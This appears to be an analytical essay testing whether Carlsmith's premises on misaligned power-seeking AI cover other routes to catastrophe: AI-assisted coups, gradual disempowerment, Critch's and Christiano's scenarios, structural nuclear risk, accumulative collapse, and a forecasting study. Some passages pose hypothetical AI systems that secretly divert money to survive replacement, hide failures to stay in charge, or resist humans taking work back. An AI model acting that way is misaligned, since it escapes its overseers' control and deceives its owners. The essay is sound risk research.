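One reply is that human involvement makes a practical difference. Laws and access controls can restrain people, whereas preventing an AI system from developing dangerous objectives is a technical problem. Conspirators have to communicate with one another and with their AI systems, which gives investigators something to find. A person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once. These are good reasons to use different safeguards, but they don't show that the combination falls outside Carlsmith's definition, since two APS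 systems could also differ in how easy they are to detect or control.

Carlsmith's own rule is a better answer. He counts an agent-like system as human if it is made up "in central part" of human agents, as nations and corporations are, and adds that this doesn't make such systems innocuous. In the example, the officials supply both the objectives and the strategy, so the combination counts as human and isn't an APS system.

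The rule becomes harder to apply if the officials approve whatever the AI proposes. Carlsmith similarly says that if a person performs one step in an automated process without meaningfully constraining the process, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system does that step. An agency run that way might well count as an APS system.

The takeover would still fall outside the premises if the AI were doing what its designers wanted, because premises 4 and 5 require power-seeking that is unintended and results from problems with the AI's objectives. This misalignment requirement excludes most coups, even when the AI is an excellent planner, so removing the planning requirement from the definition of an APS system would not bring them into the estimate.

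| Route to disempowerment | Where its probability belongs |
|---|---|
| People direct a capable system that doesn't plan | Residual |
| People give orders to an obedient APS system | Residual |
| An insider gives an APS system a hidden loyalty | Chain or residual, depending on whose intentions count |
| People use an APS system to seize power, then lose control of it to the system | Chain, if the other premises hold |

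Most human-led takeovers are omitted scenarios. A takeover through a hidden loyalty is an absorbed scenario, because the insider intended the system to seize power but the other designers didn't. Readers can fit this case into the premises if they take "designers" to mean the company as a whole and call the hidden loyalty a problem with the system's objectives, but not if they count the insider's intentions.

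One reason to worry about AI systems that don't plan is that great capability might arrive years before planning does, which would let people use AI to seize power long before AI could do so alone. A long gap looks less likely in 2026, when companies sell AI agents that work on software for long stretches, divide the job into steps, run code and change their approach when something fails. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require any particular internal mechanism, so long as treating the system as a planner gives good predictions, and these agents come close to meeting that condition.

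The commercial use of AI systems that plan supports premises 1 and 2, since it shows that people can build these systems and will pay for them. It is weaker evidence that the systems understand how power over people would be useful to them, and it doesn't show who would be in control during a catastrophe. An agent that can carry out a long task for a company could also carry one out for conspirators, who would then have fewer steps to supervise. Better planning could therefore increase both the risk that the premises cover and the risk that they leave out.

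### How misuse affects an estimate of misalignment

An anonymous reviewer objected that Carlsmith's report neglected correlations between existential catastrophe from misuse and from misalignment. If the two are correlated, learning that one is likely should change the estimated probability of the other.

A coup attempt could make misalignment more dangerous. The plotters would have to give their AI systems a lot of power, and they couldn't easily recruit other people to help control those systems while planning to take power from those same people. If the systems had objectives of their own, the plotters would already have given them much of what they needed for a takeover.

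Misuse could also make misalignment less dangerous. The same reviewer suggested that misuse might provide warnings that lead people to correct problems in time. And if an AI system conquered a country and handed it over to the person who had ordered the conquest, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

The correlation affects Carlsmith's estimate even though misuse is outside its scope. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone attempts a coup with AI, and the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 13% in futures with an attempt and 3% in the others. The overall chance of such a catastrophe is 20% × 13% + 80% × 3%, or 5%. A reader who ignores misuse because the report excludes it might picture only the futures without a coup attempt and answer 3%, which is too low. If coup attempts instead lowered the risk from misalignment, mostly by serving as warnings,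 ignoring them would make the estimate too high.

Carlsmith's credences should therefore take account of futures in which people misuse AI as well as those in which they don't.

Adding a separate estimate of misuse risk to the 5% could count some futures twice, such as those in which plotters use AI to seize a country and then lose control of the country to their own AI systems. A combined figure should instead be the 5% plus the probability of misuse catastrophes in which at least one of the six premises is false.

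## Whether humans can lose control without AI seeking power

In a coup that relies on obedient AI systems, someone still seeks power. People could also lose control of the future without anyone trying to take it, by letting AI systems do more and more of the work of running society until people can't take that work back. Carlsmith's premises require AI systems to seek power, so this kind of catastrophe would mostly fall outside them. Some people doubt that it could happen unless the AI systems were misaligned. If they're right, the premises may cover more of these cases than they seem to.

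### What premises 3 to 5 say about the cause

Premises 3 and 4 concern AI systems that seek power in unintended ways "because of problems with their objectives". Premise 5 is that "some of this power-seeking" grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power. Because of the word "this", premise 5 would be false if humanity permanently lost power for some other reason.

Carlsmith describes misaligned power-seeking as an active effort by an AI system, so a system that merely ends up with power doesn't count. The effort also has to come from a faulty objective rather than a mistake. An AI system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has done something its designers didn't intend, but it was trying to do what they wanted. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

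The power-seeking can be peaceful, gradual and open. Carlsmith's examples include AI systems trying to make people more reliant on them, and he says a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. A takeover that took thirty years and broke no laws could satisfy all six premises if AI systems had been trying to gain the power they ended up with.

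### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without any AI system trying to gain power. They call this process gradual disempowerment and contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that people in AI safety usually discuss. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do now for two reasons. People deliberately control these institutions to some extent, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't function without people, which gives whoever runs them a reason to look after people's interests.

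A government that cares nothing for its citizens still needs them to pay taxes, fight in the army and staff the ministries, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs workers who will accept its wages and customers who can afford its products. Even a political slogan spreads only if people repeat it. This dependence on people protects them without requiring anyone's goodwill, but the protection is weak, and plenty of governments have exploited the people they relied on.

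AI weakens the protection by offering a replacement for people in nearly every role. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a conference version of the same argument, mentions economic labour, decision-making, artistic creation and companionship. No single replacement has to be harmful. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans may treat its patients better and more cheaply.

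In the economy, people lose influence as their share of income falls. Companies produce what buyers will pay for, and if automated firms have most of the money, most production will serve them. Because automation makes goods cheap, people might still grow richer in absolute terms for a long time while having less and less say over what the economy produces.

States could become like what political scientists call rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, and so have less need to bargain with them. If automated companies supplied most tax revenue, and AI systems did the work of officials, police and soldiers, many more governments would be in that position. People might keep the right to vote, but their rulers would have fewer practical reasons to respect the result.

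Ideas currently die out if people don't want to pass them on. If AI systems write most of the books, select most of the news and act as friends to millions of people, ideas could spread because they suit AI systems or hold people's attention, whether or not they benefit anyone.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. Voters who lost their jobs to automation would normally ask the state to tax the companies that replaced them. But by then those companies might be funding most of the state's budget and lobbying the government more skilfully than any voter could. The voters might also be getting their political opinions from the companies' products. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

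The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that this process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might last just a few years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, argues that such accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI advances without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because the early stages of disempowerment might prevent the later ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes a version in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford to meet their basic needs. Long before everyone reached that point, there would be many unemployed people who could still vote, protest and riot. Companies that sell to consumers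 would also lose customers and have less to spend on AI.

The scenario is therefore most plausible if AI replaces people as customers, soldiers and officials at about the same time as it replaces them as workers. If people lose their jobs much earlier than these other roles, they will have both a grievance and the means to act on it. Generous welfare payments could remove the grievance, but they would leave people dependent on whoever pays.

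### The scenario and the six premises

In the table below, "not needed" means that gradual disempowerment could happen even if the premise were false. "Broad reading only" means that the scenario fits the premise only if one interprets the premise's terms loosely.

| Premise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Met | Systems that can replace managers, officials and strategists would almost certainly qualify, alone or in combination |
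| 2. Strong incentives | Met | Organisations that replace people with faster, cheaper systems gain an advantage |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | Not needed | Safe systems could be easy to build, and people might delegate more to them because they are safe |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Broad reading only | An institution's drift away from human interests would have to count as power-seeking by AI |
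| 5. Permanent disempowerment | Broad reading only | Nearly everyone permanently loses power, but not because AI systems sought it |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Met | Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be an existential catastrophe |

According to the conference version, people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". This scenario falls outside Carlsmith's premises because every AI system could be pursuing the goal its operator gave it while society as a whole moves away from what people want. The slow pace alone doesn't put it outside them, and neither does the lack of coordination, since the premises never required AI systems to coordinate.

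Premise 4 fits poorly even when read broadly, because it requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. While automated companies produce cheap goods, economic statistics could show enormous gains, and it would be hard to say which losses count as damage.

The judgment about premise 3 affects the estimate most. Carlsmith's credences imply a 31.2% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. In those futures, people have powerful planning systems, strong reasons to use them and no great difficulty making them safe. If one in ten of those futures ended in gradual disempowerment, this route alone would contribute 3.1 percentage points to the residual, about three-fifths as much as the 5.1% from all six premises. The one in ten is hypothetical, and the probability of a process with no clear starting point or decisive event is especially hard to estimate.

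Technical progress on safety would reduce the risk from misaligned power-seeking, but it could make gradual disempowerment more likely. People have far fewer reasons to stop an AI system from running a ministry if it has never disobeyed an instruction than if it is unreliable.

### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

In two earlier scenarios, humans also lose control without any one AI system causing it, but both scenarios rely more on faulty objectives than gradual disempowerment does.

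In the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", which leads to a slow catastrophe. Suppose a city uses AI systems to run its police force and rewards them for reducing reported crimes. The systems could do that by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. If companies, schools and governments all relied on systems like this, the figures could keep improving while the things people cared about got worse, and people might depend on the same systems to tell them how things were going.

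The city's systems don't need to be APS systems, so the scenario doesn't need premise 1 or premise 2. It comes closer to premises 3 to 5 than gradual disempowerment does, because the objective is at fault. The city wanted less crime but trained its systems to reduce crime reports. Making crimes harder to report isn't an attempt to gain power, though, so all three premises fit only if read broadly. They would fit better if the systems also hid their failures to stay in charge, since trying to keep power also counts as seeking it. If people permanently lost any real ability to steer society, premise 6 would probably be true as well.

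The second part of Christiano's post needs no such stretching. In it, training produces influence-seeking behaviour, which eventually causes sudden breakdowns. When Carlsmith discusses how a catastrophe could result from the combined effects of many uncoordinated systems, he cites a "second scenario" by Christiano, apparently this one, and doesn't mention the first.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), imagines competing companies that adopt software able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated ones start trading mainly with each other, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers and given them generous retirement packages. They sell people an abundance of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. Regulators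 can't follow the companies' activities, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In the first version, software replaces the managers first, and companies stop using banks that people run. In the second, software replaces the engineers first. In the third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it doesn't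 matter much who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explain such a process more than what particular firms do.

Critch's companies fit Carlsmith's premises better than either of the other scenarios does. Their software can plan, and competition forces everyone to use it, so the first two premises are true. The companies' real objectives are networks of parameters that nobody understands, and Critch says these objectives turn out to be "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". Their facilities are "well-defended", and in the version with automated banks, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war. If defending the facilities counts as an attempt by AI systems to keep power, premises 3 to 5 are true as well, and human extinction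 satisfies premise 6.

For this reason, the story is weak evidence that aligned AI systems could bring about the same ending. Critch says that people could explain the ending either by the combined behaviour of many AI systems or by the competitive pressure on all of them, and that the two explanations are compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first suggests giving the systems a strong preference against harming or marginalising people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. But because the companies in the story have bad objectives from early on, we can't tell from it whether the first remedy would have been enough.

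### Competition as a motive and as a route

Carlsmith also discusses at length how competition could lead people to deploy unsafe systems. Making a system safe takes time, and a company that takes the time may fall behind one that doesn't. If it skips safety work to catch up, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. Deploying a risky system can make sense for each company, because one more adds little to the total danger and most of the harm would fall on other people. He compares this to carbon emissions. He adds that the least cautious companies could, over time, end up with the most powerful systems.

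In that account, competition is dangerous because it leads people to deploy misaligned systems, which then do the harm. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require misaligned systems. If safe AI cost no more than unsafe AI and worked just as well, nobody would gain by deploying an unsafe system, and the danger Carlsmith describes would largely disappear. But a company that kept human managers would still lose business to one that replaced them with safe AI, and a country that insisted on human officials might still fall behind one that didn't.

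Carlsmith also expects people to become "a greater and greater drag" on fast automated systems, which would push companies towards removing people altogether. But he mentions this while explaining why people would build APS systems, which supports premise 2. He doesn't treat the removal of people as something that could by itself cause humanity to lose control.

He gives a good reason not to assume the worst about competition. Drug companies also compete fiercely and gain a lot from being first, yet regulation, legal liability and the market have kept their safety standards fairly high. These safeguards would be less effective against gradual disempowerment, because they mostly respond to harm that someone can identify. When a population slowly loses its influence over the economy, there is nobody obvious to sue, as there is when a drug damages a patient's liver, and people may be benefiting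 from lower prices. Governments could still protect human roles directly, for example by reserving certain decisions for people, but in Critch's story countries with strict rules either relax them or lose their importance.

### How much "in aggregate" covers

Under premise 5, the power-seeking scales up "in aggregate". Carlsmith intends this to cover many scenarios with multiple AI systems and no single culprit, though it doesn't cover all of them. He says that misaligned power-seeking by many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe even if no single system causes it.

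Suppose ten thousand AI systems each manage a different company's investments. Each one quietly moves a little money into accounts its owners don't know about, so that it can keep running if they try to replace it. None takes enough to matter on its own, and none knows about the others, but together they come to control a large part of the economy. Premise 5 covers this case as written, because every system is seeking power in a way its designers didn't intend.

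In one hypothetical case, each AI system does what its company wants. Farmland is a good investment, so each system buys some and reports the purchase, and the owners are pleased. Eventually the companies own most of the farmland and people can't afford food. Nobody intended this result, but the systems acquired power only in ways their companies intended, so there is no misaligned power-seeking to add up.

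Someone could still fit the second case into the premises by treating all ten thousand systems as one. Carlsmith allows a combination of simpler systems to count as a single planner, but these systems don't share a plan, and a market isn't usually a planner. A market also has no designers whose intentions we could compare with its behaviour. Carlsmith suggests that "unwanted" may be a better word than "unintended" for behaviour in situations the designers never considered. He doesn't use it in general because it would also cover AI systems' ordinary mistakes, which people don't want either.

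A fully automated company is a better candidate for a single system, since it makes plans and its founders had a purpose for it. Carlsmith notes that human organisations remain guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be, which is close to the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He counts a company as human if people are a central part of it, so a company that automates one job after another eventually stops being human. Its attempts to gain market share would count as human behaviour while people did the work, but might count as misaligned power-seeking once AI systems did it, even if the company behaved in much the same way. The rule sets no threshold for how many people have to leave before this happens.

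Reading "in aggregate" broadly enough to include such cases also makes Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 hard to use. He reached it by asking whether people would regain control after AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. He thought a frightening accident might lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an accident, which would make it harder to stop, but no AI system would be trying to prevent people from stopping it. Anyone who includes this route would need a new estimate for premise 5 that accounts for both differences.

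### When people hand over power willingly

People might also give up power willingly. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems may be right, as long as humanity chooses it on purpose and "with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". If humanity knowingly decided to let obedient AI systems govern, no AI system would have sought power in an unintended way, so premises 4 and 5 would be false.

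Most handovers would probably be less deliberate. A company director might let an AI system negotiate contracts because the company's rivals already do, and a mayor might let one draft the budget because it makes fewer mistakes. Each agrees to a particular change, without anyone agreeing to all the changes together. Carlsmith describes similar pressure with an imaginary species of engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will do intellectual work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines and plan election campaigns, so candidates who refuse their help lose. Hiring the chimpanzees is voluntary in one sense, but politicians who want to stay in office have little choice.

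Whether the premises cover a loss of control depends on what the AI systems were doing while people made these decisions. Suppose a city lets an AI system advise on its water supply, and after ten years of excellent results gives it full control. If the system was simply good at the job, the handover belongs in the residual. If it performed well in order to gain control, and its designers didn't intend that, its behavior was misaligned power-seeking and the handover could be part of the chain. The residents would have seen the same results in either case, and would have handed over control just as willingly.

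People who voluntarily hand their work to AI systems may later be unable to take it back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. The AI workforce would then be much more powerful than humans, who would have no other way to get the work done. It could stop people from reversing the change, and the AI employees, who would by then be doing most of what gets done in the world, wouldn't want it reversed. If they did resist, a voluntary handover would have become an attempt by AI systems to keep power, which the premises cover if the designers didn't intend it.

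But people could also be unable to take power back even from AI systems that would give it up immediately. They might no longer know how to run the electricity grid or the tax system, or any country that returned to human management might be vulnerable to countries that hadn't. No AI system would be resisting, so this case would stay in the residual.

### Whether aligned systems would prevent it

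There is a strong argument that gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI after all. If people's AI systems understood their interests and tried to serve them, those systems would presumably notice that their users were losing control. They could warn their users, suggest reforms, and help them vote, invest and negotiate more effectively. People would fail to hear about the danger only if their AI systems were incompetent, which is unlikely by that stage, or weren't really trying to serve them.

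The argument also applies to Critch's companies. A company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can be as automated and efficient as its rivals, trade with them, and make the same profits, which it would then use as the shareholders wished. If every company were like this, people would still own the economy even though they did none of the work. Competition might force companies to automate, but that wouldn't explain why they would end up working against their owners.

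One answer is that only some people are owners. An AI system that serves a company's shareholders has no particular duty to anyone else, and neither does one that serves a government. Someone who has lost their job, owns no shares and lives in a state that doesn't need their taxes could have a perfectly loyal AI adviser and still have nothing to bargain with. This answer explains well how most of humanity could lose control, but it leaves the owners in control. If they stay in control permanently, the result looks more like a small group holding power over everyone else than like humanity as a whole losing it.

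A better answer is that a warning doesn't solve a problem that requires many people to act together. Carlsmith makes this point about misaligned AI, with climate change as his example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. An aligned AI system could tell every company director that automation was slowly disempowering humanity. Each director might believe it and still automate, since stopping alone would ruin the company and change nothing. A system that obeyed the law could advise the government to make changes, but it couldn't help people force them through illegally.

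Aligned AI systems might make it easier for people to act together. They could negotiate agreements between countries or thousands of companies, check compliance, and find compromises that people had missed. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests as one possible remedy. Nobody knows whether such delegates would be good enough to overcome the pressure to compete, and much depends on whether people get them before losing most of their influence.

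It also matters what the systems are aligned with. If they serve whatever their users currently want, and living with AI companions and AI-made culture gradually changes what people want, the systems could follow those changes. A person who had lost all interest in politics would get few warnings about losing political influence, or might ask not to hear them.

Competition could also reintroduce misalignment. An aligned AI system might honestly tell a company that it could build a more capable successor, with a 90% chance that the successor would be aligned too. A cautious company would refuse, but it might feel forced to accept if its rivals had accepted similar offers. After seven such replacements, the chance that every successor had been aligned would be about 48%. A catastrophe that began this way could satisfy Carlsmith's premises, since companies would end up using unsafe systems because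 safe ones couldn't compete. In that version, the critics are right that the scenario needs misalignment, even though every company started with an aligned system.

Mowshowitz separates the two problems into phases. In the first, people lose if they fail to solve alignment or prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they enter a second phase, in which they could still lose control gradually. Carlsmith is more optimistic about what would happen after the first phase. In a footnote, he disagrees with Critch's view that researchers should focus on interactions among many AI systems serving many different people. He says he would feel "substantially better" if people could reliably align AI with its designers' intentions, but he doesn't argue the point or say how much risk would remain.

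## Whether human disempowerment is the right outcome to estimate

Carlsmith's premises end with AI systems permanently taking power from nearly all of humanity, but AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without taking power. It could make a nuclear war more likely, or leave societies so fragile that a single shock destroys them. The survivors would lose almost everything. Anyone estimating the risk from AI has to decide whether to count such outcomes, and by what date they must happen.

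### What disempowerment includes and leaves out

Extinction can make premise 5 true, because it leaves humans with no power, but only if AI systems cause it by seeking power. If a medical AI makes a mistake while designing a vaccine and the vaccine kills everyone, that doesn't make the premise true. Wars and collapses don't count either, however many people they kill, unless they result from misaligned power-seeking. Permanent rule by a few people with obedient AI systems is also excluded.

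The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, defined the outcome differently when it surveyed a group of forecasters in 2023. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified only if it began before 2100 and kept annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

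| Event | Carlsmith's premises | Institute's existential catastrophe | Institute's wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize control, and billions of people live on comfortably | Yes | No | No |
| An AI accident kills everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| People use AI in a war that kills most of humanity, and the rest recover | No | No | Yes |
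| A few people use AI to run a miserable surveillance state | No | No | Yes |

One participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive, to which they tentatively assigned 10%. They had not become more optimistic about humans keeping control of AI. Under Carlsmith's definition, such takeovers could still count as existential catastrophes, so the forecast could have stayed at 65%.

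### When AI makes war more likely

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where someone misuses a system or a system malfunctions. They wanted people to also consider structural risk, meaning harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and conditions under which people and states act.

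Nuclear deterrence is a good example. Two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each could strike back after an attack, which they can do largely because submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find. Suppose one country trains an AI to search satellite images and sonar recordings, and the AI locates launchers so well that the country's rival can no longer count on striking back. The rival might put its missiles on higher alert, let lower-ranking officers launch them, and plan to fire as soon as its radar shows an attack. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to use its missiles before it lost them, and the first country, knowing this, would have a reason to strike even sooner. A radar fault that would previously have caused only a brief alarm could then start a war.

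The AI in this scenario works as intended and never fires a weapon. The danger exists even if the country that built it has no plans to attack, because its rival only has to fear an attack. Making the system more accurate would increase the danger. Other uses of AI could make war less likely, for example by helping officers recognise false alarms, so AI could raise or lower the overall risk of war.

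The effect on existential risk depends heavily on what happens after a nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 20%, and that one in twenty such wars permanently destroys humanity's potential. AI would then add half a percentage point of existential risk, about a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.1%. Most of the extra wars would be terrible but not existential catastrophes, so an estimate of existential risk would not count them.

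Treating each country and its AI as a single power-seeking system wouldn't make this war fit Carlsmith's premises, because people are still a central part of both countries. Even if the leaders had handed the decision to AI, a system designed to fire on warning isn't seeking power in a way its designers didn't intend.

### Collapse after many smaller harms

In the nuclear case, a single change in incentives leads to a war. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers catastrophes with many smaller causes. What she calls the decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

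Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself.

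An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have taught people to distrust one another. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Countries preoccupied with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

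The earlier harms matter because they remove the usual means of recovery. A society without them might recover from the same blackout after a few bad weeks, because people would believe official instructions and neighbouring countries would send engineers.

The scenario is more convincing about how a collapse would spread than about why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Interconnection explains why a failure in one region could reach the others, but not why nobody could ever rebuild, and most economies recovered from Covid-19. The scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a possibility. A permanent collapse would need some further cause,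 such as an engineered pathogen that continues to kill survivors. Kasirzadeh includes AI-assisted bioterrorism among the background threats, but it plays no part in the final sequence.

She also answers critics who say that such a complex process is too unpredictable to be useful in assessing risk. She argues that the complexity makes the model more realistic and gives researchers a reason to look for early warning signs and simulate how the harms interact. She leaves those simulations to future work and gives no probability for the accumulative route, so nobody can yet use her account to estimate this part of the residual.

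Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith's report as an example of the conventional view, in which catastrophe is sudden and decisive, but Carlsmith's premises also allow AI systems to take power over decades. Her scenario differs from his in what causes the catastrophe and how it ends, as a comparison with the nuclear case shows.

| Premise | War after AI weakens deterrence | Collapse after many smaller harms |
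|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Not needed, since finding launchers doesn't require planning | Not needed, since simpler systems can cause most of the harm |
| 2. Strong incentives | Not needed | Not needed |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | Not needed, since the AI works as intended | Not needed, since many of the harms come from misuse |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | False, because the damage doesn't come from AI seeking power | False, unless AI agents attacked the grids to gain power |
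| 5. Permanent disempowerment | False, because no AI system takes power | False, because the AI systems fail too |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Doesn't apply, because it concerns only the loss of power in premise 5 | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |

The cyberattack comes closest to fitting the premises on a broad reading. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who ordered it, but she describes networks of hijacked devices that have developed "agentic abilities". If AI agents attacked the grids to avoid being shut down, the attack could satisfy premise 4. Premise 5 would also require their power-seeking to grow until it disempowered humanity. A reader could stretch "disempowerment" to mean that nobody controls the future any more, but would still have to attribute the whole collapse to those agents and ignore the years of damage that made it possible. Both scenarios are therefore omitted on any ordinary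 reading.

### How forecasts changed with the outcome and the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics who had previously put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and two were experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May reading background material, arguing online and in video calls, and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

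All this work did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

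The groups' answers to other questions were much closer in some respects:

| Outcome and period | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any outcome in the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any outcome in the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

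Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed less about a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. When only the outcome changes (third row), the concerned group's median falls from 167 times the sceptics' to less than 5 times, but the difference grows from about 20 to 27 percentage points. The broader outcome therefore brings the groups closer only if disagreement is measured as a ratio. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduces both the ratio and the difference.

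The wider outcome also changes which group looks more worried. The sceptics' median estimate was a 4% chance that people would deliberately use AI to make human well-being very low by 2100, for instance through a global surveillance state, while the concerned group's was 2%. For equally low well-being that AI caused without people intending it, the medians were 2.5% for the sceptics and 1% for the concerned group. Those two outcomes make up most of the sceptics' 7.6%. If the Institute had recruited people by how much they feared an AI surveillance state, some of the sceptics might have been in the concerned group.

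The date matters because the groups expected trouble at different times. The concerned group gave the wider set of outcomes a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The sceptics' figures add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because the 30% comes from a separate question about whether none of the outcomes would happen, and medians for different questions needn't be consistent. About four-fifths of the sceptics' total was for the period after 2100, which the main question about existential catastrophe hardly covered.

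Another question came closer to Carlsmith's premise 5. The Institute asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls between the two medians. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about what AI would be able to do. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, so the answers can't replace estimates of a catastrophe.

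These results come from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. The 40% and 30% are also not estimates of existential risk, because the wider set doesn't require the harm to be permanent. A war that halved the population would count even if humanity recovered within a century. Small risks also add up over 1,000 years. A constant chance of 0.036% a year comes to about 30% over that period but less than 3% by 2100. Two people can therefore give similar answers for the millennium but disagree about whether the next few decades are an emergency.

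### The case for a narrow outcome

The study also shows that similar forecasts of a broad outcome can hide disagreement. The concerned group's forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, but the two groups had different outcomes in mind. The concerned group was thinking mostly of this century and, above all, of extinction, while the sceptics were thinking mostly of later centuries and, at least for the period before 2100, of misery. When asked whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 12% and the sceptics 0.02%. Those two figures would be far more useful than the broad forecasts to someone deciding whether to fund research on AI systems' objectives.

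In reviewing Carlsmith's report, Lifland suggested estimating the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and humanity is fulfilling its potential, much as players of strategy board games often aim for positions from which they are likely to win. Carlsmith replied that this was too broad, because a reviewer would have to judge how likely people are to misuse aligned AI, how likely the future is to be mediocre without any obvious disaster, and how likely existential catastrophes unrelated to AI are. Two reviewers might then give very different answers because they disagreed about pandemics. If both instead estimate disempowerment by misaligned AI, they can go through the premises and find the one they disagree about.

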